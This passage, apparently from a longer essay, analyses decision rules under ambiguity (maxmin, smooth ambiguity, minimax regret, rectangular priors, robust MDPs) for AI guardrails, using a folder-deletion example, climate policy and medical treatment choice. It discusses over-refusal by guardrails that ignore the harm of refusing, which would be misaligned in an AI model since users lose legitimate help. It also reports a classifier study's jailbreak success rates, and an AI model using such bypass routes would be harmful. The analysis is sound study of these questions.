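| 0.1 | 0.69 | Delete |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | Delete |
| 0.8 | Just below 0 | About indifferent |
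| 1 | −0.32 | Leave alone |
| 2 | −1.51 | Leave alone |
| 10 | −2.70 | Leave alone |
| Toward infinity | −3 | Leave alone |

Both ends of the table follow from the formula. For small θ, the certainty equivalent is approximately the average expected utility minus θ/2 times its variance across models. As θ approaches 0 the penalty disappears, which leaves the posterior average. (Some learning algorithms that use ensembles also subtract a penalty for disagreement.)

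For large θ, the term for the worst model swamps the others, and the certainty equivalent is approximately

$$-3 + \frac{1}{\theta}\ln\frac{1}{0.05} \approx -3 + \frac{3}{\theta}.$$

The second part shrinks to 0 as θ grows, and it would do so with any positive weight in place of 0.05. With a weight of one in a million, for example, the numerator would be 13.8 instead of 3, but the limit would still be −3. So in the limit, the smooth rule becomes maxmin over *every* model with positive weight, however implausible. Klibanoff and colleagues prove a general version of this result.

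Since θ multiplies utility, its effect depends on the units utility is measured in. A θ of 1 makes the agent quite cautious here because the models' expected utilities are up to 4 units apart. If they were 0.04 apart, the same θ would make almost no difference.

### The value of cutting emissions

Millner and colleagues applied the smooth rule to DICE, the economist William Nordhaus's model of the world economy and climate, in which emissions warm the planet and warming reduces output. They compared two fixed policies, business as usual and a path of emission cuts meant to keep carbon dioxide at or below 560 parts per million, twice the pre-industrial level.

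For each possible climate sensitivity, DICE gives a path of future consumption under each policy. Each of the 20 distributions then gives an expected utility for the policy, and φ combines the 20 results. Millner and colleagues gave each distribution a weight of 1/20 because they had no objective way to distinguish between them. They expressed the benefit of the cuts as a percentage increase in a constant level of consumption per person.

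Millner and colleagues used a power function for φ instead of an exponential one. Its coefficient of ambiguity aversion, ξ, isn't on the same scale as θ. At ξ = 0 the planner averages. Other economists had estimated from laboratory experiments that plausible values of ξ lie between 5 and 10, and Millner and colleagues took 10 as their main case.

They also varied how much damage warming does. In the standard version of DICE, 2.5 °C of warming costs 1.7% of world output and 5 °C costs 6.5%. The economist Martin Weitzman considered 6.5% remarkably low and proposed a damage function that matches DICE at 2.5 °C but reaches 25% at 5 °C.

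With Weitzman's steep damages and a discount rate of 0.1% a year on future wellbeing, the emission cuts were worth about 20% of consumption to a planner who averaged and about 45% to a planner with ξ = 10. With the standard DICE damages, ambiguity aversion barely mattered. As ξ rose further under steep damages, the benefit leveled off at the value calculated from the worst model for each policy, as the folder's certainty equivalent levels off at −3.

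The damage function matters so much because the 20 distributions differ in ways that are important mainly at high temperatures. If even 5 °C of warming reduces output by only 6.5%, it makes little difference which distribution is right, even to a planner who dislikes not knowing.

Millner and colleagues treat climate sensitivity as ambiguous but take the damage function as known in each calculation, although they say that scientists can only speculate about the consequences of warming by around 5 °C or more. They left damages out of the ambiguity analysis because nobody had credible probability distributions for them. This is a weakness in the study, because the choice between two damage functions, which lies outside the set of 20 models, determines whether ambiguity aversion matters at all. Someone who builds a guardrail for an AI system could easily do the same by applying a careful rule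 to the uncertainties that are easy to model and fixing the others by assumption.

### When pessimism means doing less

Millner and colleagues show that a more pessimistic planner may or may not cut emissions more, depending on which facts are in doubt.

A planner who chooses *how much* to cut has to compare the benefit of a slightly larger cut under each model. The smooth rule tells the planner to average these small benefits using adjusted weights, proportional to

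$$\mu_m \, \varphi'\big(\mathbb{E}_m[u(f)]\big).$$

Since φ is steeper at low expected utilities, models that predict a bad outcome get more weight. With the exponential φ and θ = 0.5, the folder example's high-harm model would go from a weight of 0.05 to 0.27. (These weights apply to small changes in a plan. The choice between deleting and refusing depends on the certainty equivalent instead.)

Greater ambiguity aversion leads to larger emissions cuts if the models with the worst outlook are also the ones in which cutting helps most. Millner and colleagues illustrate this with two models. Emissions affect the climate in only one of them, so the future is worse in that model and cutting is more useful. A pessimistic planner gives that model more weight and cuts more.

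Pessimism about the cost of cutting emissions, by contrast, leads a planner to cut less. If two models agree about the climate but differ on the cost of cuts, the one with higher costs predicts a worse outcome for any planner who makes some cuts. Further cuts also have a smaller net benefit in that model.

Millner and colleagues expect concern about climate damages to outweigh concern about the cost of cutting emissions, because the harm from extreme warming would be much larger than even a high estimate of that cost, which they put at about 10% of world output for a strict target. They argue this from orders of magnitude and did not calculate it, since their calculations don't treat costs as ambiguous.

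Peixin Liu and co-authors later applied the smooth rule to all three kinds of ambiguity. According to KeAi's *Multiple climate ambiguities and optimal carbon emission abatement decisions*, a publisher's summary of the study, aversion to ambiguity about climate sensitivity and damage raises the optimal cut in emissions, while aversion to ambiguity about costs lowers it. If the decision-maker thinks estimates of warming or its damage are overstated, the optimal cut can fall sharply, even to zero.

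In the folder example, pessimism always favors leaving the folder alone, but only because that option is worth 0 under every model.

### Epstein's paradox

The main appeal of the smooth rule is that it separates beliefs from attitudes. The weights μ describe what the agent believes about its models, and φ describes how much it dislikes not knowing which model is right. If this separation holds, a designer could measure people's θ in one setting and use it in another, or improve an agent's information without changing how cautious it is.

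Epstein (2010) challenges this in *A Paradox for the "Smooth Ambiguity" Model of Preference* with a variation on Ellsberg's urn. A color urn holds one red ball and two others, each blue or green. A draw from a second urn, the label urn, determines their colors. The label urn holds one ball labeled r and two labeled b or g in unknown proportion. If the draw is r, the color urn has one ball of each color. If it is b, both non-red balls are blue, and if it is g, both are green.

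A person can bet on the color or on the label. Someone averse to ambiguity should presumably show Ellsberg's pattern for both urns, preferring r to b, but b-or-g to r-or-g. If anything, the aversion should be stronger for the label urn, since the person knows less about it. The chance of drawing blue from the color urn is at least 1/9, whereas the label urn may contain no b.

The smooth rule seems incompatible with this. In Epstein's setup, the models are the possible compositions of the color urn, so a bet on the label is a bet on which model is right. The rule assumes that people maximize expected utility on such bets, using a single set of probabilities, but the previous section showed that no such set fits Ellsberg's pattern.

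Epstein then supposes that the label urn has 90 balls, 30 of them labeled r, and that someone reveals there are at least 20 of each of the other labels. A bet on blue should now be more attractive, because it is less ambiguous. But by symmetry, the person considers b and g equally likely both before and after the announcement, and Epstein takes the weights to be one third each in both cases. Since the weights haven't changed, only a change in φ can explain a different choice, and φ was supposed to be a fixed attitude. Epstein concludes that it is unjustified to measure φ in the laboratory and then use it in a model of financial markets.

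Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2012) reply in *On the Smooth Ambiguity Model* that Epstein has put the uncertainty in the wrong place. The person doesn't know the composition of the label urn, so the models should be its possible compositions. To cover both of Epstein's scenarios with one setup, they use a label urn with six balls, two of which are labeled r. The urn then has five possible compositions, with zero to four balls labeled b.

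A bet on r wins with probability 1/3 under every model, while a bet on b wins with probability 0, 1/6, 1/3, 1/2 or 2/3, depending on the model. If the weights are symmetric, b's average probability is also 1/3, so a person with a strictly concave φ prefers r. The same reasoning makes b-or-g better than r-or-g, which completes Ellsberg's pattern. Learning that there is at least one b and one g rules out the two most extreme compositions. This changes the weights but not φ, and the bet on b becomes more attractive, as it should.

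Epstein anticipated this move and objected that it makes the theory impossible to refute. If the label urn exists only in the person's mind, as a belief about how someone filled the color urn, an economist could always redescribe the possibilities until the theory fit the person's choices. Klibanoff and colleagues answer that researchers can test the assumption with physical urns, and that the description isn't arbitrary because it has to represent all the information the person has.

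The reply handles the example well, but the result depends heavily on what counts as a model. Suppose the middle and high-harm models describe two types of folder, and the company's records show that five out of six folders like this one are the middle type. Then the uncertainty between them is ordinary risk, and the two should form a single model with a weight of 0.30 and a harm probability of about 0.042. The posterior average is still 0.0132. But the expected utility of deleting is now 0.17 under the worse of the two remaining models, so maxmin, alpha-maxmin and the smooth rule all lead to deleting the folder, for any α or θ.

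The numbers 0.25 and 0.05 are the same in both versions, but it can matter whether they are known frequencies or rough judgments about rival theories. Averaging treats both kinds of number the same way, so a designer who averages doesn't have to decide which kind they are. The other rules require the designer to sort the uncertainty into these two layers, and sorting it differently may change the decision.

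Epstein's second experiment concerns diversification. Two urns each contain 50 balls, red or blue in unknown proportion, and were filled by people who have never been in contact. A person can bet on red from one urn or put half of the bet on each. Epstein thinks there is no reason to prefer the split, since the urns are unrelated and neither bet hedges the other. Maxmin also gives no reason to prefer it, because both urns might contain no red balls. Under the smooth rule, an ambiguity-averse person prefers the split.

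Klibanoff and colleagues have the stronger argument here. Bad luck with both urns is less likely than bad luck with one, and a cautious person would normally value that. Maxmin doesn't count this benefit because it ignores how likely the worst combination is. Klibanoff and colleagues also cite an experiment by Robin Cubitt, Gijs van de Kuilen and Sujoy Mukerji that found evidence of a link between ambiguity aversion and a preference for splitting.

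### Comparing the three rules

The rules differ most in how they treat a model that almost nobody believes. In the first section, an agent with only the low-harm and middle models deleted the folder. Under maxmin, it refused once it added a third model with a harm probability of 0.06, even though that model had a weight of one in a million.

Deleting is worth −0.2 under that model, so alpha-maxmin leads to refusing only if α is above 0.83. The smooth rule would need a θ of about 69 to do the same, far beyond the values that mattered earlier, so in practice the new model has no effect.

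If the new model makes harm certain, deleting is worth −19 under it. An agent using alpha-maxmin then refuses when α is above 0.05, and one using the smooth rule refuses when θ is above about 0.69. Under the smooth rule, the model's tiny weight limits its influence much less than before, because φ multiplies that weight by a factor that grows exponentially with the predicted loss. At θ = 1, about 14 extra units of loss offset a millionfold reduction in weight. An agent using the smooth rule can therefore safely ignore implausible models that predict mild harm, but a sufficiently catastrophic prediction can dominate its decision almost as completely as under maxmin.

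| Rule | Inputs | Free parameter | Effect of adding an implausible model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maxmin | A set of models, without weights | None once the set is fixed | Can reverse the decision however small the model's weight, but only toward greater caution |
| Alpha-maxmin | A set of models, without weights | α, the weight on the worst case | Can reverse the decision in either direction if the model is more extreme than the others, however small its weight |
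| Smooth ambiguity (exponential φ) | A set of models and a weight for each | θ, the strength of ambiguity aversion | Usually negligible if the predicted harm is mild, but can be decisive if θ times the predicted loss is large |

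## A new treatment, when refusing can also harm

In the folder example, leaving the folder alone was worth 0 under every model, so refusing gave up at most the small gain from deleting. Refusing can do much more harm in medicine. Suppose a health service knows from long experience that its standard treatment works for 60% of patients. A new treatment might work far better or far worse. If the service keeps the standard treatment and the new one is better, some patients who could have recovered will stay ill.

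In *Statistical Treatment Rules for Heterogeneous Populations*, Manski (2004) asked how a planner in this position should use data from a randomized trial. The planner decides what share of a large group of similar patients gets each treatment, and wants as many as possible to recover. The new treatment's success rate, β, could be anything from 0 to 1, and each possible value counts as a model.

### Why a maximin planner ignores the trial

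Suppose first that there is no trial. If a share z of patients gets the new treatment, the overall recovery rate is

$$0.6(1-z) + \beta z.$$

The worst case is β = 0, which leaves 0.6(1 − z). This is highest at z = 0, so a maximin planner gives nobody the new treatment.

With a trial, the planner chooses a rule in advance that turns the number of successes, n, into a share z(n). Manski and Tetenov (2007), in *Admissible treatment rules for a risk-averse planner with experimental data*, follow Wald and judge a rule by its average result over repeated trials. For a planner who cares only about the recovery rate, that is

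$$0.6 + (\beta - 0.6)\,\mathbb{E}_\beta[z(n)].$$

A rule that never uses the new treatment scores 0.6 for every β. Any other rule uses it after some trial results, and those results have a positive probability even if β is, say, 0.5, so the rule scores less than 0.6 for that β. The maximin planner therefore never uses the new treatment, however large the trial is and whatever it finds. Manski and Tetenov leave maximin out of their analysis for this reason, describing it as "entirely ignoring the sample data".

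The loss a maximin planner avoids by keeping the old treatment can be tiny. Suppose a planner runs a trial with 1,000 patients and switches everyone to the new treatment if more than 600 recover. This rule does worst when β is about 0.59, because a lucky trial can then easily mislead the planner. Even then, the average recovery rate is about 0.5975, compared with 0.6 under the old treatment. If β is 0.9, the rule almost always leads to the switch, and 90% of patients recover. A maximin planner gives up that gain to avoid a possible loss of 0.0025.

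Savage had made a related complaint in 1951, which Manski quotes in his lecture slides, *Statistical Decision Theory for Treatment Choice*. Savage called the minimax rule "ultra-pessimistic" and objected that it can lead people to act as if they were completely ignorant, no matter how many relevant experiments they have done.

The result depends on keeping every β in the set after the trial. If 950 of the 1,000 patients recover, a β of 0.5 is extremely unlikely but not impossible, so it still counts toward the worst case. If the planner instead dropped every value outside a 95% confidence interval, which would run from about 0.94 to 0.96, and applied maximin to the rest, everyone would get the new treatment. Manski's finding is therefore a strong argument against maximin without a cutoff, but a much weaker one against taking the worst case over a set of plausible values that shrinks as data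 come in. With the cutoff, however, a very misleading trial could leave patients worse off than under the standard treatment.

A cutoff helps less when the data can't answer the question. In *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2023) consider a government that has results for a policy from other countries. Even unlimited data from abroad may not establish whether the policy would help or hurt at home. They prove that in a broad class of such problems, it is optimal under maximin to ignore all the data and keep the status quo.

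### Minimax regret

Savage proposed a different rule, minimax regret. For each option, the planner works out the regret under every model, meaning the shortfall from the best option available if that model is true. The planner then chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest:

$$\min_{c}\ \max_{s}\ \Big[\max_{d} w(d,s) - w(c,s)\Big].$$

Here w(c, s) is the value of option c if model s is true, and d ranges over all the options.

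With no trial data, there are two possible mistakes:

- If β is above 0.6, everyone should have had the new treatment. The regret is (β − 0.6)(1 − z), which is largest at β = 1, where it equals 0.4(1 − z).
- If β is below 0.6, nobody should have had it. The regret is (0.6 − β)z, which is largest at β = 0, where it equals 0.6z.

Raising z reduces 0.4(1 − z) and increases 0.6z, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, at z = 0.4. The planner gives the new treatment to 40% of patients, and the maximum regret is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24.

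| Share given the new treatment | Regret if it never works | Regret if it always works | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 0.4 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |

In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) gives a general formula for the share and defends splitting as a way to diversify. Splitting guarantees that some patients get the worse treatment, but it avoids the risk that all of them do.

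Splitting isn't always possible. An agent must either delete a folder or keep it, although it could delete it with a probability of 0.4. If the planner can neither split the group nor randomize, *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022) shows that the smallest achievable maximum regret is the lower of two values: the maximum regret from giving everyone the standard treatment and the maximum regret from giving everyone the new one. In this example the lower value is 0.40, and everyone gets the standard treatment. If the standard treatment worked for only 40% of patients, the two values would be reversed and everyone would get the new treatment, but a maximin planner would still refuse it.

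An averaging planner who considers every β equally likely expects the new treatment to work for 50% of patients, and so also starts by giving it to nobody. If a trial is run on one patient and that patient recovers, the average rises to 2/3 and the planner gives everyone the new treatment.

The minimax-regret choice also changes with trial data, though less abruptly. According to Manski, when every β is possible, the planner can come close to the minimax-regret rule by switching to the new treatment if its success rate in the trial is higher than the standard treatment's. In the 1,000-patient example, this reduces the maximum regret from 0.24 to less than 0.003.

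Manski and Tetenov compared minimax regret with the common practice of adopting a new treatment only if it beats the old one in a statistical test at the 5% level. In trials with more than ten patients, the maximum regret of the test-based rule was typically about five times as large. The test-based rule does better than minimax regret if the new treatment is worse, but loses much more if the new treatment is better.

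Minimax regret is still sensitive to extreme models. If the planner could rule out any β above 0.7, the largest possible regret from refusing would fall from 0.4 to 0.1, and the share given the new treatment would drop from 40% to about 14%. Including an implausibly optimistic model raises that share, because it increases the largest possible regret from refusing. As with alpha-maxmin, a designer who worries about far-fetched models has to consider both optimistic and pessimistic ones.

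### Options that nobody picks

Stoye (2011) derived averaging, maximin and minimax regret from a shared framework of axioms, which makes it easier to see what each rule gives up. *Maximin Safety* (Gulko and Leung, 2015) restates the axioms. In its version, maximin and minimax regret both require complete and transitive rankings within a given menu of options, both favor hedging, and neither treats one model as more likely than another.

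Minimax regret and maximin differ on independence, the condition that Gilboa and Schmeidler weakened. Under minimax regret, mixing every option on the menu with the same third act doesn't change the ranking. The third act adds the same amount to every option under each model, so it cancels out when the planner subtracts each option from the best one. Under maximin it doesn't cancel out, so the ranking can change, as it did when the bets on Ellsberg's urn were mixed with a bet on yellow.

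In return, minimax regret gives up menu independence. Suppose that a disease has one of two causes, nobody knows which, and all patients must get the same treatment:

| Treatment | Recovery rate, cause 1 | Recovery rate, cause 2 | Maximum regret without C | Maximum regret with C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| C | 0 | 1 | – | 0.6 |

The planner chooses A when only A and B are available, but switches to B once C is also available. Nobody gets C, and the recovery rates for A and B haven't changed. The planner switches because C raises the standard for cause 2, which makes A look worse.

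The statistician Herman Chernoff raised this objection in 1954. One of Stoye's axioms limits the problem. Adding an option that isn't strictly best under any model can't change the ranking of the others, so a plainly useless treatment has no effect. C can change the ranking because it would be the best choice if cause 2 were the true cause.

Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, treats such reversals as the behavioral sign that a person perceives ambiguity. This is useful for detecting ambiguity but doesn't give the planner a reason to switch from A to B. The problem may be worse for a guardrail, because an agent seeking approval for B could get it by adding C to its list of proposals. Under maximin, an option's score doesn't depend on what else is on the list.

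Minimax regret may also fail to give a unique answer. Montiel Olea and colleagues show that if the data are consistent with a wide enough range of effects, infinitely many rules minimize maximum regret, and these rules can recommend different policies for the same data.

### Harm estimates that leave out refusal

A guardrail that compares an action's worst-case harm estimate with a threshold includes no estimate of the harm from refusing. In effect, it treats this harm as zero.

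Suppose the server in the folder example is nearly full. If the agent leaves the folder alone, the server crashes with probability 0.3 under every model, and a crash also counts as a harm of 20. Deleting the folder prevents the crash.

| Model | Value of deleting | Value of refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Low-harm | 0.98 | −6 |
| Middle | 0.80 | −6 |
| High-harm | −3 | −6 |

Deleting is better under all three models. But its worst-case harm estimate is still 0.2, above the threshold of 0.05, so the guardrail blocks it.

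Pessimism isn't to blame here. Maxmin favors deleting, because −3 is better than −6, and so does minimax regret. The mistake is to take the worst case over the action alone. (A later section covers work by the AI safety nonprofit LawZero that compares an action's harm with the harm from abstaining.)

Scoring refusal by its own worst case won't always be enough. Montiel Olea and colleagues note that when both the new policy and the status quo could turn out arbitrarily badly, maximin typically ranks all decision rules the same. Regret can still distinguish between them because it compares the options under the same model.

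Repeated refusals also do harm by preventing learning. Manski, in *Status Quo Deference and Policy Choice under Ambiguity*, points out that a society that defers to the status quo may never learn the merits of innovations. Similarly, a guardrail that blocks every action of some type produces no evidence about how such actions turn out, so its estimates of their harm may stay high.

### The precautionary principle

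The same dispute has a long history in environmental and health policy. In its strong form, the precautionary principle forbids an activity that might cause serious harm until someone shows that it is safe. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that this principle is paralyzing because it forbids every option, including doing nothing. Strict drug testing protects some patients from dangerous drugs but denies others drugs that would have helped them. In Sunstein's view, the principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook others.

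Manski's problem fits this description. If harm means failing to recover, the new treatment's worst-case probability of harm is 1 and the standard treatment's is 0.4. A limit of 0.05 on that probability would rule out both treatments.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner defends a narrower version in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006). Drawing on John Rawls, he recommends maximin only when the decision-maker lacks reliable probabilities and cares little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees, and when the other options could have unacceptable outcomes. Gardiner also requires the threats considered to be realistic.

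These conditions answer Sunstein's objection, but they leave the principle covering far fewer cases. The original folder example may qualify if the agent's weights are unreliable and losing the files would be intolerable, since refusing gives up only 1 unit. The treatment problem doesn't qualify, because a rise in the recovery rate from 60% to 90% matters a great deal to patients. The nearly full server doesn't either, since refusing could lead to a serious loss. In each case, someone has to examine the consequences of refusing before deciding whether to be pessimistic.

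When a language model refuses a request, the user often goes without help. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a study from the AI company Anthropic, measured how often this happened with filters that screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs for dangerous content, such as help with chemical weapons. An early version withstood attacks well but refused too many harmless requests to be practical. In automated tests, a revised version reduced the success rate of attempts to get around the model's safeguards from 86% to 4.4%. It increased the refusal rate in a sample of real user traffic by 0.38 percentage points.

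At that rate, a million conversations would include about 3,800 extra refusals. Whether that is worth it depends on what the users needed, but a refusal rate counts a request for a poem the same as an urgent question about a drug overdose.

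## An agent that pays to avoid free information

A guardrail can sometimes gather more evidence before it judges an action. Before deleting the folder, the agent in the earlier examples could look up when someone last opened it, or ask the team whether anyone still needs the files. An agent that maximizes expected utility with a single set of probabilities never expects to do worse by looking at free information, because it can ignore what it finds and do what it would have done anyway.

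A maxmin agent can expect to be worse off after receiving free information, and will sometimes pay to avoid it. Ellsberg's urn, which holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow, shows this.

### From black to red

Suppose the agent has to name red or black, and wins a prize worth 1 if the ball is either that color or yellow. It is then choosing between the bets "red or yellow" and "black or yellow". Let q be the probability of black, which can be anything from 0 to 2/3. Yellow then has probability 2/3 − q.

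If the agent has to choose before learning anything, it names black, because "black or yellow" is worth 2/3 whatever q is, and "red or yellow" only 1/3 in the worst case. Now suppose that someone draws the ball and tells the agent whether it is yellow before the agent has to choose. If it is yellow, the agent has won and its choice makes no difference. If it isn't, the agent applies Bayes' rule to every distribution in its set:

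$$P(\text{red} \mid \text{not yellow}) = \frac{1/3}{1/3 + q}, \qquad P(\text{black} \mid \text{not yellow}) = \frac{q}{1/3 + q}.$$

As q rises from 0 to 2/3, red's probability of winning falls from 1 to 1/3, and black's rises from 0 to 2/3. The lowest probability is now 1/3 for red and 0 for black, so the agent names red.

An agent that foresees the switch knows that accepting the information will leave it with the "red or yellow" bet. That bet is worth 1/3 to it now, while choosing without the information is worth 2/3. If the prize is $100 and each dollar is worth the same to the agent, it should be willing to pay up to about $33 to stay ignorant.

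The agent switches because the bet on yellow hedges the bet on black. Once it knows that the ball isn't yellow, it has no hedge against the uncertainty about black.

A narrower set reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. If the agent considers only urns with 20 to 40 black balls, its lowest probability of winning is 5/9 for "red or yellow" and still 2/3 for "black or yellow". After it learns that the ball isn't yellow, the lowest probability is 3/7 for red and 2/5 for black, so it still switches to red. It would pay about $11 to avoid the information.

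### Dilation

The agent began with an exact probability of 1/3 for red, then learned something true and ended up with a range from 1/3 to 1. Statisticians call it dilation when the range widens whichever way the evidence turns out.

Here is an example with two coins. One is fair. The other lands heads with an unknown probability p, which could be anything from 0 to 1. Someone tosses both out of sight and announces only whether they match. If they match, the probability that the fair coin landed heads is

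$$\frac{\tfrac12 p}{\tfrac12 p + \tfrac12 (1-p)} = p,$$

and if they don't match, it is 1 − p. In both cases, a probability that was exactly 1/2 now ranges from 0 to 1.

Suppose a ticket pays $100 if the fair coin landed heads. Before the announcement, the ticket is worth $50 to a maxmin agent, which would buy it for $40. After either announcement, its worst-case value is $0, so the agent would sell it for $1. The agent therefore loses $39 for certain, unless it foresees the loss and either turns down the ticket or pays the announcer to keep quiet.

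There is some reason for the probability to become vague, because the announcement links the fair coin to one the agent knows nothing about. But the agent knew beforehand that it would hear one of the two announcements and that either would make the probability vague. If an agent instead averages over the possible values of p, and its beliefs about p are symmetric around 1/2, its probability for the fair coin stays at 1/2 throughout.

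### The case against ambiguity aversion

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009) object in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature* that most economists would consider it absurd to avoid information or let irrelevant sunk costs affect a decision.

The urn also shows how sunk costs can affect an agent's choice. Suppose the agent is sometimes offered the choice between red and black with a free bet on yellow, as above, and sometimes without one. Ellsberg's pattern is to plan on black in the first case and red in the second. Once the agent learns that the ball isn't yellow, it faces the same choice between red and black, from the same urn, in both cases. Hanany and Klibanoff (2007), in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, point out that an agent that considers only what can still happen must then name the same color in both cases, so it has to break one of its plans. To keep both plans, it would have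 to name black if it has lost a bet on yellow and red if it never had one. Its choice would then depend on a bet that can no longer pay anything.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein also complain that the "beliefs" in this literature aren't beliefs in the usual sense, because there is no useful account of how to update them. There are several rival accounts. Under one, maximum likelihood updating, the agent keeps only the priors that gave the observed event the highest probability. In the urn, that leaves the prior with no yellow balls, under which black has probability 2/3 and red 1/3. The agent now names black after learning that the ball isn't yellow, so it keeps the plan that it broke before and breaks the other one. Hanany and Klibanoff say that the agent reverses at least one of the two plans under every standard updating rule.

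In *Two out of three ain't bad*, Marciano Siniscalchi replied that the odd behavior reflects a trade-off that comes naturally with ambiguity, in which the agent gives up free information in exchange for commitment. If the urn agent could commit to black first, it wouldn't care whether anyone then told it about yellow. It would pay the $33 to stop its later self from switching to red.

This explains the behavior well but only partly defends it. People pay to commit themselves in advance when they expect to choose badly later, but here the later self has the same values, more information and no failure of willpower. Commitment may be easy for an AI system, though, because a designer can fix the response to each possible finding before the system looks.

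Nehring offers two other replies. The first is that if ambiguity aversion is rational, people may have to get used to the trouble it causes over time. The second, which he prefers, is to drop the assumption that the agent can rank every pair of options. Suppose the agent ranks one bet above another only when that bet is better under every prior. It then has no preference between "red or yellow" and "black or yellow" before the news, and none between red and black afterward, so no preference is reversed. But the agent still has to name a color, and it needs a further rule for choosing one.

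### Making the set rectangular

In *Recursive Multiple-Priors*, Epstein and Schneider (2002) keep the maxmin rule and the updating of every prior, but restrict the set of priors. They want the agent to be dynamically consistent, so that if it will prefer one plan to another whatever it learns next, it already prefers that plan now. Under their axioms, this requires a rectangular set, which contains every combination of one prior's probabilities for the next piece of news with other priors' probabilities for what follows.

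The urn's set of distributions isn't rectangular. A single number, q, fixes both the chance of yellow and the split between red and black, so a distribution with little yellow must have a lot of black. To make the set rectangular, the agent has to let the chance and the split vary separately. The set then includes a distribution that combines the chance of yellow from an urn with no yellow balls with the split from an urn with no black ones. This distribution gives red a probability of 1, although the agent knows that only 30 of the 90 balls are red.

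Under that distribution, "black or yellow" is certain to lose, so it is now worth 0, while "red or yellow" is still worth 1/3. The agent prefers "red or yellow" from the beginning, has no reason to change its mind, and no longer pays to avoid information. But it also no longer makes the choice that maxmin was supposed to explain.

Epstein and Schneider also consider an urn with between 15 and 45 black balls, and the ranking reverses there too. By their formula, the value of "black or yellow" falls from 2/3 to 4/9, below the 1/2 for "red or yellow". They accept that dynamic consistency is problematic in this setting. They show that the enlarged set depends on what the agent expects to learn. If the news were whether the ball is red, the original set would already be rectangular. So two agents with the same knowledge of the urn can value the same bet at 0 and at 2/3 because they expect to learn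 different things.

Their defense is that the set in the maxmin formula need not be a list of the possibilities the agent believes in, because it also reflects how the agent reasons about the future, working backward one step at a time. This is a significant concession for a designer who wants the worst-case harm estimate to come from a plausible model.

They make a better case for processes in which the odds at each step can vary separately. One of their examples is a random walk, a quantity that goes up or down by 1 at each step. The agent knows only that the chance of going up lies in some interval around 1/2. If the chance at one step doesn't restrict the chance at the next, the set is rectangular without any enlargement.

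Mild versions of ambiguity aversion don't avoid the conflict. *Dynamic Consistency and Rectangularity for the Smooth Ambiguity Model* (Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko, 2022) derives a similar condition for the smooth rule. Gul and Pesendorfer (2018) propose an updating rule that works by backward induction, but their agents may care about when they learn something.

### Robust Markov decision processes

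Rectangularity is also a standard assumption in reinforcement learning with uncertain dynamics. In a Markov decision process, an agent in state s takes an action a, receives a reward r(s, a), and moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on s and a. In a robust Markov decision process, the agent has a set of possible transition probabilities and looks for the policy with the best worst case over that set.

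With a separate set P(s, a) for each state and action, and no link between the sets, the agent can work backward:

$$V(s) = \max_a \min_{p \in P(s,a)} \Big[ r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s')\, V(s') \Big].$$

Here V(s) is the worst-case value of being in state s, and γ is a discount factor that gives later rewards less weight. At each state, the agent needs only the worst probabilities for the next step. If the sets were linked, the worst probabilities at one state could depend on which model was worst elsewhere, and the agent could no longer work out the value one step at a time. This gives researchers a practical reason to assume rectangularity, whether or not it describes what the agent knows.

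Using a separate set of models for each step makes the agent more pessimistic, because it can assume a different worst model at every step. Suppose an agent moves a database in ten steps, alternating between two networks. It knows that exactly one network is faulty, but not which one, and that each use of the faulty network has a 10% chance of destroying the data. Five of the steps must use the faulty network, so the chance of success is 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or about 59%. With separate sets for each step, the worst case is that whichever network the agent is using is always the faulty one, and the chance of success is 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 35%. For a job with 40 steps, the chances are about 12% and 1.5%.

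If both networks might be faulty, 35% is an appropriate worst case. But the agent knows that only one is, and the rectangular set leaves out that fact. The agent's calculation therefore changes which network is faulty to get the worst case at each step, which no model in the original set allows.

### Remembering the plan

Hanany and Klibanoff keep the original set of priors and Ellsberg's choices, and let the agent's updated beliefs depend on what it had planned to do. Suppose the probability of black ranges from 1/4 to 5/12. If the agent updates every prior after learning that the ball isn't yellow, the probability of red ranges from 4/9 to 4/7. The lowest probability is 4/9 for red and 3/7 for black, so the agent switches to red.

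Under their approach, the agent updates only some of the priors, chosen so that its original plan still looks best. It can keep the range from 1/2 to 4/7 if it had planned on red, or from 4/9 to 1/2 if it had planned on black. In both cases, the agent carries out its plan and has no reason to avoid information.

Although the two ranges share the value 1/2, Hanany and Klibanoff show that the agent cannot always use it in both cases. They add a third option that pays 19/36 whether the ball is red or black. The original plans are still best beforehand, but to stick to them the agent now needs a probability of red of at least 19/36 in one case and at most 17/36 in the other.

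They also show that their kind of consistency, which covers only the best available plan, can't be made much stronger. If the agent must also preserve its ranking of the other options, no updating rule for maxmin works in general.

An agent like this is consistent, but its probabilities depend partly on its own plans. Two guardrails with the same models and evidence could report different harm estimates because their agents had made different plans, and an auditor would have good reason to object to that.

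Infra-Bayesianism, a framework developed by the AI safety researchers Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, gets to a similar place without discarding any models. The agent instead keeps a record of what its plan would have earned in the cases that the evidence has ruled out. Writing under the names Diffractor and Vanessa, in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, they explain the idea with a fair coin. The agent sees how it lands, says "heads" or "tails", and gets a reward that depends on which of two environments it is in:

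- In Copy, it gets 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise.
- In Reverse Heads, it gets 0.5 if the coin lands tails, whatever it says. If the coin lands heads, it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

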